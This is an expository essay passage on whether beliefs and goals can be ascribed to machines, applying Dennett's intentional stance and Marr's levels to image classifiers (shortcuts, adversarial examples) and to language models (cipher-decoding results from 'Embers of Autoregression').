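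The flag fits both descriptions, but if the filter also reports a probability, the observer can tell them apart, because it will print 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other. This assumes that the filter uses the printed number to decide. That is easy to check in the program that Androutsopoulos and colleagues wrote, because the probability and the cost ratio are separate quantities that a programmer can read and change. Someone who raises the cost ratio from 9 to 999 can predict that the filter will flag less, which they could not have predicted from the function f alone.

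Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example where it matters which description is right. A drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, but a drone with a harmless goal is also dangerous if its map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address. Someone who sees only that the drone is descending towards traffic can't tell whether the fault is in its goal or its map, and correcting the map won't help if the fault is in the goal. Levine treats how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its goals and beliefs as a problem for current mathematical research.

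### When can a machine's states count as beliefs?

One line of that research examines a machine's internal states. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider a machine that updates its internal state whenever an input arrives. To interpret the machine, an observer chooses a hidden variable, a model of how that variable produces the inputs, and a map from each internal state to a probability distribution over the variable. The distribution is the belief that the observer ascribes to the machine in that state. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' theorem gives from the old belief and the input.

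One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input, heads and tails, and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. Suppose one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. Each head then doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them, so a stored difference of 3 stands for odds of 8 to 1. But the observer could equally choose coins that land heads three-quarters and one-quarter of the time. Each head would then triple the odds, and the same stored 3 would stand for odds of 27 to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the machine's workings favours either.

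Consistency depends only on the machine's internal dynamics, so the ascribed beliefs can meet this requirement even if they are completely wrong about the world, and the coin they describe may not exist. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history, could determine which interpretation is correct. A later paper in the same line, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), treats the choice of map as the observer's, not the system's.

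The requirement does rule some things out. Every machine has a trivial interpretation in which there is nothing to be uncertain about, but a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial one only if some changes of state are impossible for some inputs. So a finite machine has no interesting beliefs on this definition if it is so noisy that any input might send it from any state to any other.

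Such a machine, at best, reasons without wanting anything. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard kind of decision problem. There is a hidden state that the agent can't see directly, the agent receives sensor readings that depend on it, and each action earns a reward that also depends on it. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A machine has a consistent interpretation as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions:

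- The beliefs assigned to its internal states follow Bayes' theorem.
- In every internal state, its output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

Their worked example comes from a problem with two hidden states that the mathematician Sondik had already solved. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the hidden state is state 1. The machine takes action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0, which the observer reads as certainty that the hidden state is state 2. The machine takes action 1, which according to the model moves the world from state 2 to state 1 half the time. It then receives a sensor reading that has a probability of one-fifth in state 1 and three-fifths in state 2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of state 1 is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. The machine's own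 updating rule, which is just a formula for changing m, also gives 0.25.

Dennett asks whether the intentional stance improves predictions, whereas Biehl and Virgo assume the observer already knows the machine's dynamics and ask whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals fits them. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives any. Their definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes systems that only approximate it. This severely restricts its application to trained neural networks, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee exact updating.

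*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers a system's policy and ignores its internal workings. It combines belief and goal in a single object called a teleo-environment. This is an imagined environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and may produce a success signal at any step, whether or not the system can detect it. An observer may ascribe a teleo-environment to a system if no other policy would have a higher chance of achieving success in it at least once. By this standard every system has some permissible beliefs and goals, because all policies do equally well in an environment where success never happens.

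A stricter demand is that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that someone who knew the ascribed beliefs and goal could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy meets this demand for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random.

The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) constructs an environment around the policy. At each step, the environment sends a random sensor reading and produces success with probability 3/4, as long as the system has done exactly what the policy would do. After a single deviation, success becomes permanently impossible. A system that follows the policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while any other system has some chance of deviating before its first success, and so some chance of failing. The chance of success at each step must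 be less than 1, because if success were certain at the first step, nothing the system did afterwards would matter. Conversely, a policy that chooses at random, such as that of a language model whose software picks tokens at random, can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of other policies and at least one of them must do as well as the mixture.

This is the trivial utility construction applied to beliefs instead of desires. Earlier, we assumed that the odd-letter spam filter wants to do whatever it does, and now we assume it believes that it will fail if it does anything else. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent this way would ever be fruitful. But the theorem is a problem for anyone trying to recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour, because optimal behaviour has no such feature beyond being deterministic.

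Their framework also shows how hard it can be to infer beliefs from actions, even when the goal is known. Suppose a system succeeds at its first step nine times in ten and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which environment it is in. To succeed at the next step, it must take action A in X or action B in Y. Since only one success counts, and it has already succeeded if it is in X, it should always choose B. An observer might conclude that it believes it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely. More generally, an observer can always interpret the beliefs of an optimal system as following Bayes' theorem, provided the observer also updates them as if the system had just learned that it had not yet succeeded.

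These theorems establish which ascriptions are permissible, but not which are good. McGregor and colleagues identify this as the main gap in their account, which also doesn't compare the intentional and physical stances. They suspect that the answer depends on the limits under which real systems operate, and one of their examples shows why limits matter. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and the driver has no memory. A driver who turns off at each exit with probability q succeeds with probability (1 − q) × q, which is highest when q is one-half, so the only best policy for a driver without memory is to toss a coin at every exit. Random behaviour can therefore be evidence of a goal, but only to an observer who knows that the driver has no memory. Even then, the ascribed beliefs do not update consistently from one exit to the next.

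Dennett expected the surplus of interpretations to shrink as systems became more complicated. A simple thermostat has a state that we call a belief about the temperature of a room, but with different attachments the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As it gains eyes that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, fewer and fewer other jobs suit it, until in practice only one reading of its states makes sense. Dennett added that this happens "practically (but never in principle)", and he was right about the principle, because a made-to-measure environment exists for every deterministic policy, however complicated. The added abilities and tasks make that kind of interpretation more and more laborious to write down, while "it wants to keep this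 room warm" stays short.

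## Which description fits a classifier?

An image classifier that tells wolves from huskies takes in a grid of pixels and gives a probability for each label. To describe it at Marr's computational level, we first have to choose which of three functions we are describing. The training objective defines the function that would score best on photographs like those in the training set. The learned mapping is the function the trained network computes on every possible grid of pixels, including grids no camera would produce. The intended task is to name the animal in the picture.

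Marr's cash register doesn't raise this difficulty, because its engineers wanted a machine that adds and built one. The builders of a classifier choose an objective and some examples, and hope that the resulting function does what they intended.

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to networks have not settled on one candidate. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list questions for the computational level that cover all three: what behaviour is desirable, what the system is capable of, and which objectives shape its functions. Davies and Khakzar (2024) report in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that Hamrick and Mohamed chose the objective. For a reinforcement-learning agent, Hamrick and Mohamed put maximising reward at the computational level and the training procedure at the algorithmic level. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models* that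 people tend to think they know what problem a network is solving because they wrote its loss, even though they often fail to predict its abilities from the objective, the data and the architecture.

### The function that minimises cross-entropy

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. For each training photograph, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero.

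Some photographs are ambiguous. Suppose that of all the photographs that look exactly like a certain blurry one, 80 per cent show wolves and 20 per cent show huskies. If the network gives "wolf" a probability of q, its average loss on them is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.69 if q is 0.5, 0.50 if q is 0.8, and 0.93 if q is 0.99. The network does best by giving the true proportion, and overconfidence greatly increases its loss.

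The same holds for any number of labels. Let p(y) be the true probability of label y given the image, and q(y) the network's probability. A network that outputs q instead of p has an extra average loss of

Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The extra loss, Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], can't be negative. The logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, so Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] is at most Σ p(y) [q(y) / p(y) − 1], which equals Σ q(y) − Σ p(y). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so this difference is zero. The extra loss is the negative of a sum that is at most zero, so it is at least zero. It equals zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every label.

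The objective therefore supplies both parts of a computational-level account. The "what" is the function that maps each image to the true probability of each label, and the "why" is that no other function has a lower average loss. This function is also useful in practice, because someone who has the true probabilities can choose the best action however bad each kind of mistake is, as the owner of the spam filter could. The account is not trivial, because the developers choose the loss and collect the photographs before the network produces any outputs.

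But the average covers only images from the training distribution, so the network could output anything for an image that never occurs there without increasing the loss. The result also describes the best possible function, which training may not reach. With a finite set of distinct photographs, a network could even reduce its training loss to zero by memorising every label, so developers test it on photographs they have held back.

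### Many functions with the same low loss

Testing a network on photographs held back from training can expose memorisation, but it can't show that the network has learned the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes were put in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where stars appear rather than what they look like.

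At least three rules label every training picture correctly: going by shape, going by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A network using any of them could bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, so the objective gives no reason to prefer one to another. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on new data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes a shortcut solution in terms of average loss, as one that has a low loss on the training distribution but, unlike the intended solution, does badly after a distribution shift.

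The architecture partly determines which rule a network learns when the objective doesn't. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so it could not have taken the location shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. This fits the formula, since a further cue can hardly reduce a loss that is already close to zero.

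Geirhos and colleagues use Marr's levels to discuss such cases, and warn against assuming that a network which performs as well as people uses the same algorithm. The warning is sound, but the stars and moons differ from Marr's example of adding with Arabic or Roman numerals. Two procedures for addition give the same total for every pair of numbers, whereas the shape rule and the location rule disagree as soon as a star moves. The two rules are different functions, so they already differ at the computational level.

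In a better-known example, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

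The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the answers were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each image had influenced the answer, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow or the background. The experiment was small, but it shows that even trained people can easily assume a classifier has learned the intended task when it has learned a different mapping.

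Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in the pixels. Unlike snow, these traces are generally invisible to people. They defined 22 ways of compressing an image as a JPEG file and randomly assigned one to each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each training image received its category's compression with a fixed probability, and otherwise a compression picked at random. They trained a separate network for each of several values of this probability.

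As the link between category and compression grew stronger, the networks became more accurate on test images with the same link. On the original test images, weak links didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, but strong ones did. So the networks could get better at the task defined by their training data while getting worse at recognising objects.

The cross-entropy result explains why a network would use the compression. Suppose the probability is 80 per cent and the random picks are spread evenly over the 22 compressions. An image then has its own category's compression with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/22, or about 0.81, and any other given compression with a probability of 0.2/22, or about 0.009. By Bayes' theorem, the true probability of a label given the pixels therefore includes a factor of 89 in the odds favouring the categories that share the image's compression. Using the compression is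 correct by the standard of the objective, because a network that ignored it would have a higher loss unless the rest of the image already settled the label.

Ordinary datasets contain weaker links of the same kind. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between category and JPEG settings on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to such traces, but their training recipes also differed slightly, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Blurring training images, varying their colours and turning some grey greatly reduced the sensitivity.

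### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to change a network's output. The attacker calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, then adjusts the pixels to increase the loss, keeping the total change small enough that people would still give the picture the same label.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives figures for networks trained on a 100-category version of ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50, a common network design, labelled 79.0 per cent of ordinary images correctly but only 45.9 per cent of images altered within a small limit. Researchers can reduce this weakness by adversarial training, in which the network learns the correct labels for training images altered in the same way. A ResNet-50 trained like this, with the same limit on alterations, scored 79.3 per cent on ordinary images and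 73.6 per cent on altered ones. The two networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary images but compute noticeably different functions.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors don't mean the standard network has failed to learn what its objective rewards. In their view, datasets contain patterns that predict the label well, but people don't recognise them as meaningful and a tiny alteration can reverse them. They tested this by altering training images so that an existing network assigned them to another category, then labelling the images with that category. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict those categories in ordinary images.

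*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that training on such data gives good test performance, but argues that the explanation doesn't cover every case, because some adversarial examples, which it calls adversarial bugs, don't directly use predictive patterns. The distinction matters at Marr's computational level. When an attack exploits a predictive pattern, the network is using evidence that was good in training, and the problem is a mismatch between the objective and the intended task. When an attack exploits a bug, the learned mapping is wrong in a way that no pattern in the training data justifies.

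*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and another 17 from a public ranking of robust models. It concluded that making a classifier resist small alterations to an image doesn't necessarily give it human categories. Adversarial training brings the learned mapping closer to the intended task for one kind of change to an image, but may leave it far from that task for others.

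For a trained classifier, Marr's "what" has to be the learned mapping, because that is the function the network computes. The objective and the training data provide much of the "why", because they make a cue such as snow useful. People judge the learned mapping against the intended task. A claim such as "this network estimates the probability of each label, for images like those in its training set" connects the mapping to the objective, and it can be false.

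### Dennett's objection to Marr

Dennett had a more general worry about explaining a system by the function it ought to compute. In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), he took up an objection from Ramachandran and others that Marr over-idealises the design problem. Marr presupposes that researchers can specify the function of vision and that the brain carries it out optimally. But evolution has no foresight, its "goal-specifications are not set in advance", and nothing guarantees that its solutions are the best ones.

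Neural networks come from a different process. Someone sets a goal and writes it down as a formula before gradient descent, the usual training method, begins to adjust the weights. The training objective is therefore a specifiable function, and the complaint that there may be no such function applies only to the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues note that for complex problems people mostly can't state the intended solution formally, which is why they train networks on examples. We can't write down exactly which grids of pixels show a wolf, for instance, so we train a classifier.

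Dennett's doubt about optimality also applies to the learned mapping. Gradient descent need not find the function with the lowest loss, and when several functions do equally well, the objective doesn't determine which one it finds. The adversarial bugs suggest that not every feature of a network's behaviour has a good reason behind it.

Dennett also pointed out that human engineers try to give each subsystem a single, well-defined function and insulate it from the others, to avoid side effects. Evolution does not work this way, so it can produce parts that do several jobs at once. Gradient descent does not either, and Davies and Khakzar report that researchers have found single neurons representing several concepts, even in small networks. This makes it harder to describe a network's parts at the computational level, as Marr described the retina, than to describe the whole network that way.

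Dennett still thought we should look for good reasons. Optimality "must be the default assumption", he wrote, because reverse engineers can't begin unless they can assume a rationale for what they observe. This is good advice for anyone studying a classifier, as long as they ask what would be optimal on the training data rather than for recognising wolves. Anyone who asked that while looking through the 20 training photographs would soon notice the snow.

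### Describing the learned mapping

Davies and Khakzar argue that Marr's levels apply only trivially to a trained network until someone has interpreted it. Without interpretation, a researcher can call the lists of numbers inside the network its representations and the whole sequence of calculations its algorithm. These descriptions are true of every network, but they leave unexplained what the numbers stand for and what procedure the calculations amount to.

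Their argument is mainly about Marr's algorithmic level, but something similar holds at the computational level. Saying that a classifier computes whatever function its weights determine is trivial. We can run the network on any image we like and still have no description short enough to help us predict its answer to the next one. The objective-based account isn't trivial, since it gives a definite function and a reason for it without examining the network's internals, but it may not be true of the network. Researchers have to do experiments to find out what the learned mapping is.

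These experiments can be hard to interpret, as a long-running debate about texture shows. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that standard networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape. Their evidence came from pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. The networks classified a cat with the skin of an elephant as an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these pictures didn't compare shape and texture fairly, because the texture filled the background as well as the object and included some colour and pieces of outline.

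Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They tested the networks and 20 people on 800 photographs in 16 categories. They smoothed the images to weaken texture. They cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, using a coarse grid for overall shape and a finer one for local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The percentages below are relative to each person's or network's accuracy on the original photographs.

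| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | not given here | not given here | 62% |
| People | not given here | not given here | 76% |

The basic network seems to depend mostly on local shape, and a better training recipe greatly reduces this dependence without any change of architecture. The figure for texture needs care because, by the researchers' own measure, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, and a network that relied heavily on texture could still have got by on what remained. But the older description, that these networks go by texture and ignore shape, now looks wrong or at least much too simple, even though researchers had complete access to the networks all along.

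Methods that analyse only the test image can also miss the cue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a coloured patch to training pictures of sheep, and the model learned to use the patch to identify them. It then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A standard tool that highlights the important parts of an image couldn't reveal the cause, because the patch wasn't in the image. The researchers found the cause by tracing the mistake back to the training pictures that had most influenced it.

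### "It thinks this is a wolf"

None of these findings required anyone to say what the classifier believed or wanted, though Dennett would allow us to say it. In *True Believers*, he grants the thermostat perhaps half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, while admitting that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. A classifier with a thousand categories can respond to far more differences in its surroundings than a thermostat can. But a thermostat keeps the boiler running until the room is warm, whereas a classifier gives its answer and stops, even if the answer is wrong.

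The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that Dennett should have excluded thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposes the unity condition, under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That one rule covers everything it does, so talk of wanting food adds nothing. But if an animal gets food in many ways and in response to many kinds of signal, its actions may have nothing in common except that each is likely to bring it food.

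A classifier meets at most half of this condition. Photographs of wolves vary enormously in their pixels, so the simplest description of the images that a very good classifier labels "wolf" may be that they show wolves. That gives us some reason to mention wolves when describing its state. For the classifier trained on 20 photographs, "light background at the bottom" describes the images it labels "wolf" more accurately, without mentioning wolves. Whether we may say that a network believes it sees a wolf therefore depends on whether it has learned a shortcut.

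A classifier's outputs give us no such reason to ascribe a desire to it. An animal that wants food and finds one route blocked may try another, so we can predict that it will go after the rabbit somehow. A classifier can't try other means, such as asking for a sharper photograph or looking at the animal in the picture from the other side. If we say that it wants to label the picture correctly, we can predict only the label, which we could have predicted from the function alone.

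Perhaps, then, we should ascribe the belief but not the desire. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested something like this in his notes on Dennett's lecture, *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He doubted that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals, and guessed that much more partial structures would be reasonable. He thought Dennett had set the standard too high in order to win over sceptics, and compared this to starting the number system at 2 to show that numbers are useful. He likened calling a thermostat intentional to admitting 1 or 2 to the number system, since these numbers are dull but leaving them out would spoil the theory.

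A classifier fits this proposal better than a thermostat does because it outputs a probability directly. An output of 0.8 could be read as a belief of strength 0.8, though that reading may be too simple.

That reading depends on the loss, however. Suppose the developers had used a different penalty, 1 minus the probability given to the correct label. For the blurry photographs that show wolves 80 per cent of the time, giving "wolf" a probability of q would bring an average penalty of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest when q is 1. A network trained perfectly on this penalty would label every one of them "wolf" with certainty, although a fifth show huskies. We can read a classifier's outputs as degrees of belief because cross-entropy rewards true probabilities. So McCarthy may be right that we needn't ascribe a goal to the network, but we still need to know what its developers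 trained it to do.

A defender of the intentional stance can reply that people often say "it thinks this is a wolf", and that this helps them predict what the machine will do. We can test this on the ten photographs from the 2016 experiment. Someone who follows Dennett's working rule and assumes that the classifier can see which animal is in front of it will predict eight of the ten answers correctly. Someone who says that it answers "wolf" when there is snow will predict all ten. The researchers chose the photographs to include two mistakes, so the score itself means little, but the second description is as short as the first and also predicts the mistakes.

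The defender could revise the beliefs. All 20 training photographs fit the rule that wolves come with snow, so by Dennett's standard the classifier's experience had made this "truth" available, and we could say it takes snow as a sign of wolves. This belief also predicts the mistakes. But the same photographs showed what wolves look like, and Dennett's standard gives no reason to ascribe one belief rather than the other. The training objective left the same choice open. In both cases, somebody had to test the classifier on a husky in the snow, and once we know the result, the revised belief adds nothing useful to "it answers 'wolf' when the photograph contains snow".

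The phrase is still convenient, which is the only part of the reply that holds. McCarthy noted that what people know about a thermostat is often easiest to express in terms of beliefs, even though a repairman would describe it differently. Someone whose wildlife camera has sent a false alarm can say that it thought the dog was a wolf, and listeners will understand which label it gave and why the alarm went off. The phrase causes trouble when people expect the machine to behave like a person who thought the same thing. A person who has recognised a wolf still calls it a wolf when it walks off the snow, but the classifier from 2016 would change its answer to "husky".

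## What does a computational-level account of a language model predict?

A pretrained language model is a classifier with a very large set of labels. Its input is the text so far, and its labels are all the tokens that could come next. Developers pretrain it with cross-entropy, the same loss they use to train classifiers of photographs, so the function with the lowest average loss is again the one that gives every label its true probability.

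The probabilities of single tokens also determine the probability of longer passages. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes such a model as estimating the joint probability of a whole sequence of tokens, which is the product of the separate predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

In a computational-level account of a language model, the "what" is the function that maps each context to the true probability of each next token in text like the training text, most of which comes from the Internet. The "why" is that no other function predicts that text better on average. But a trained network only approximates this function, and people rarely want a language model to predict text. They ask it to translate, do arithmetic or write programs, and the account is useful only if it can help us predict how well the model will do these tasks.

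### From predicting text to decoding ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to derive such predictions from the training objective of predicting each token from those before it (autoregression). They call this approach teleological and take it from Marr and from biology. Clark's nutcracker, for example, is a bird that buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, so a biologist would expect it to have a good memory for places. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on buried seeds.

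The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode it, you shift each letter back 13 places. There is only one correct answer, and it doesn't depend on how often people write such a sentence.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter to a language model all the same. The model has to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' theorem

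P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how likely this coded message is if the output is the correct decoding. Ideally it is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, so the second factor makes no difference. But a network's estimates are never that exact. Suppose a coded word stands for "chanted", and the network in effect estimates the first factor as 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.01 for "changed". If "changed" is 200 times as probable in that sentence, the ratio of the products is 0.9 to 2, and the network writes "changed". If the two words were equally probable, it would correctly write "chanted".

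This led McCoy and colleagues to three predictions:

- Accuracy should be higher when the correct answer is probable text.
- Accuracy should be higher on tasks that are common in the training text, because a network that has seen few examples of a task will have noisier estimates.
- The probability of the input should matter less, and mainly when the network can handle an input only by having met it before.

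These predictions don't follow from the ideal function alone, because a network that computed it would decode improbable sentences as well as probable ones. They also depend on the network's estimates being noisy, and noisier for rare kinds of text, which is a fact about how networks learn. McCoy and colleagues allow for this by counting the architecture as part of the problem the system has to solve, along with the training task and the training text.

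### What GPT-4 got wrong

The 2023 paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The enlarged version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. For the tasks that used sentences, the researchers took probable sentences from a news site. They swapped in unlikely but grammatical words to make less probable sentences, then shuffled the words of these to make the least probable strings, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They estimated probability with an older model, GPT-2. Most conditions had 100 examples, and the prompts only described the task and asked for an answer.

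The table gives some of GPT-4's results. The figures for counting letters are from Ku and colleagues.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, probable or common case | Accuracy, improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Count letters | the answer (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
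| Encode into rot-13 | the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

The mistakes also fit the Bayesian argument. The example of "chanted" and "changed" comes from a test in which the researchers replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with an unlikely one before encoding it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the correct, unlikely one. With a shift of 10, which is rare, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". If the network can extract almost nothing from the coded message, the second factor, the probability of the text itself, determines the output, and famous quotations are very probable.

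To test whether GPT-4 does better at more common tasks, the researchers counted how often each of the 25 possible shifts in a Caesar cipher appears in a large collection of web pages. The most frequent were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of these three shifts. It decoded less than 3 per cent with any other shift, including 12, although a person who can count back 13 letters can also count back 12.

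Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. All five models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second, and better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Sorting into reverse order is about 150 times rarer in Internet text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did fairly well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on this pair, and Gemini 1.0 was poor at both.

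As predicted, the probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. It did have a large effect on every model when the task was to give the birthdays of public figures. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so a model can give the right one only if the name and date appeared together in its training data. I find this result the most persuasive, because a vaguer theory that models do worse on unusual material would not have predicted a difference between birthdays and ciphers.

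McCoy and colleagues argue that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them. They found that prompting GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers but didn't remove the pattern. They also concede that the pattern isn't unique to next-token prediction. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how probable an answer is, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks.

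### What has changed since GPT-4

These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better than its predecessors overall, but it was still less accurate when the answer was improbable. On the shift cipher, it got 92 per cent right when the answers were most probable and 47 per cent when they were least probable.

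In o1, the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. It scored 100 per cent on first-letter acronyms and 99.9 per cent on second-letter ones. Since scores that high could hide a difference, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden messages were improbable, it decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens on rare ciphers and acronyms than on common ones, even though its accuracy was about the same.

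Later reasoning models decode rare ciphers almost as well as common ones. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on 25 seven-letter words for each of the 25 shifts. When asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2 per cent of the words, GPT-4o 79.5 per cent, and OpenAI's o3-mini, on its highest reasoning setting, 98.4 per cent. Even if all ten of o3-mini's errors were on the 22 rare shifts, it decoded 98 per cent of the words on those shifts, whereas GPT-4 had decoded almost none. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't exact, because single words are easier than sentences.

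Other tests also found better results with reasoning. Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, is rarer in training text than the Caesar cipher. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better on Atbash than GPT-4o, though most models still scored close to zero on more complex ciphers. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six recent models counted letters correctly 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with it. The two Claude models made no mistakes with or without reasoning.

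It is less clear what has happened to the effect of improbable answers, which still halved o1's accuracy. Chen and colleagues used only words from the most probable group, so they tested rare tasks but not improbable answers.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, found a related bias in three small models. They showed the models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. A random string is no evidence for any shift, so a model's answers reflect only which shifts it favours beforehand. All three models clearly favoured some shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred one small shift, perhaps because Caesar's cipher is so well known, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers more widely and leaned towards larger shifts. The result shows that the bias exists in current small models, but these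 are much weaker than o3-mini, so it doesn't show that the bias still causes many errors in the best models.

### Other tests at the computational level

Ku and colleagues recommend three methods for studying a language model at Marr's computational level. One is to start from the training objective, and another is to compare the model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. To predict text well, a model needs to infer things about the events the text describes, so its answers may resemble those of someone who combines evidence with prior expectations. Researchers can then work out which expectations would best explain the answers, as Cheng and colleagues did with ciphers. This doesn't require the model to carry out Bayesian inference internally. Ku and colleagues think departures from the ideal are useful too, because they show what an algorithmic-level account has to explain.

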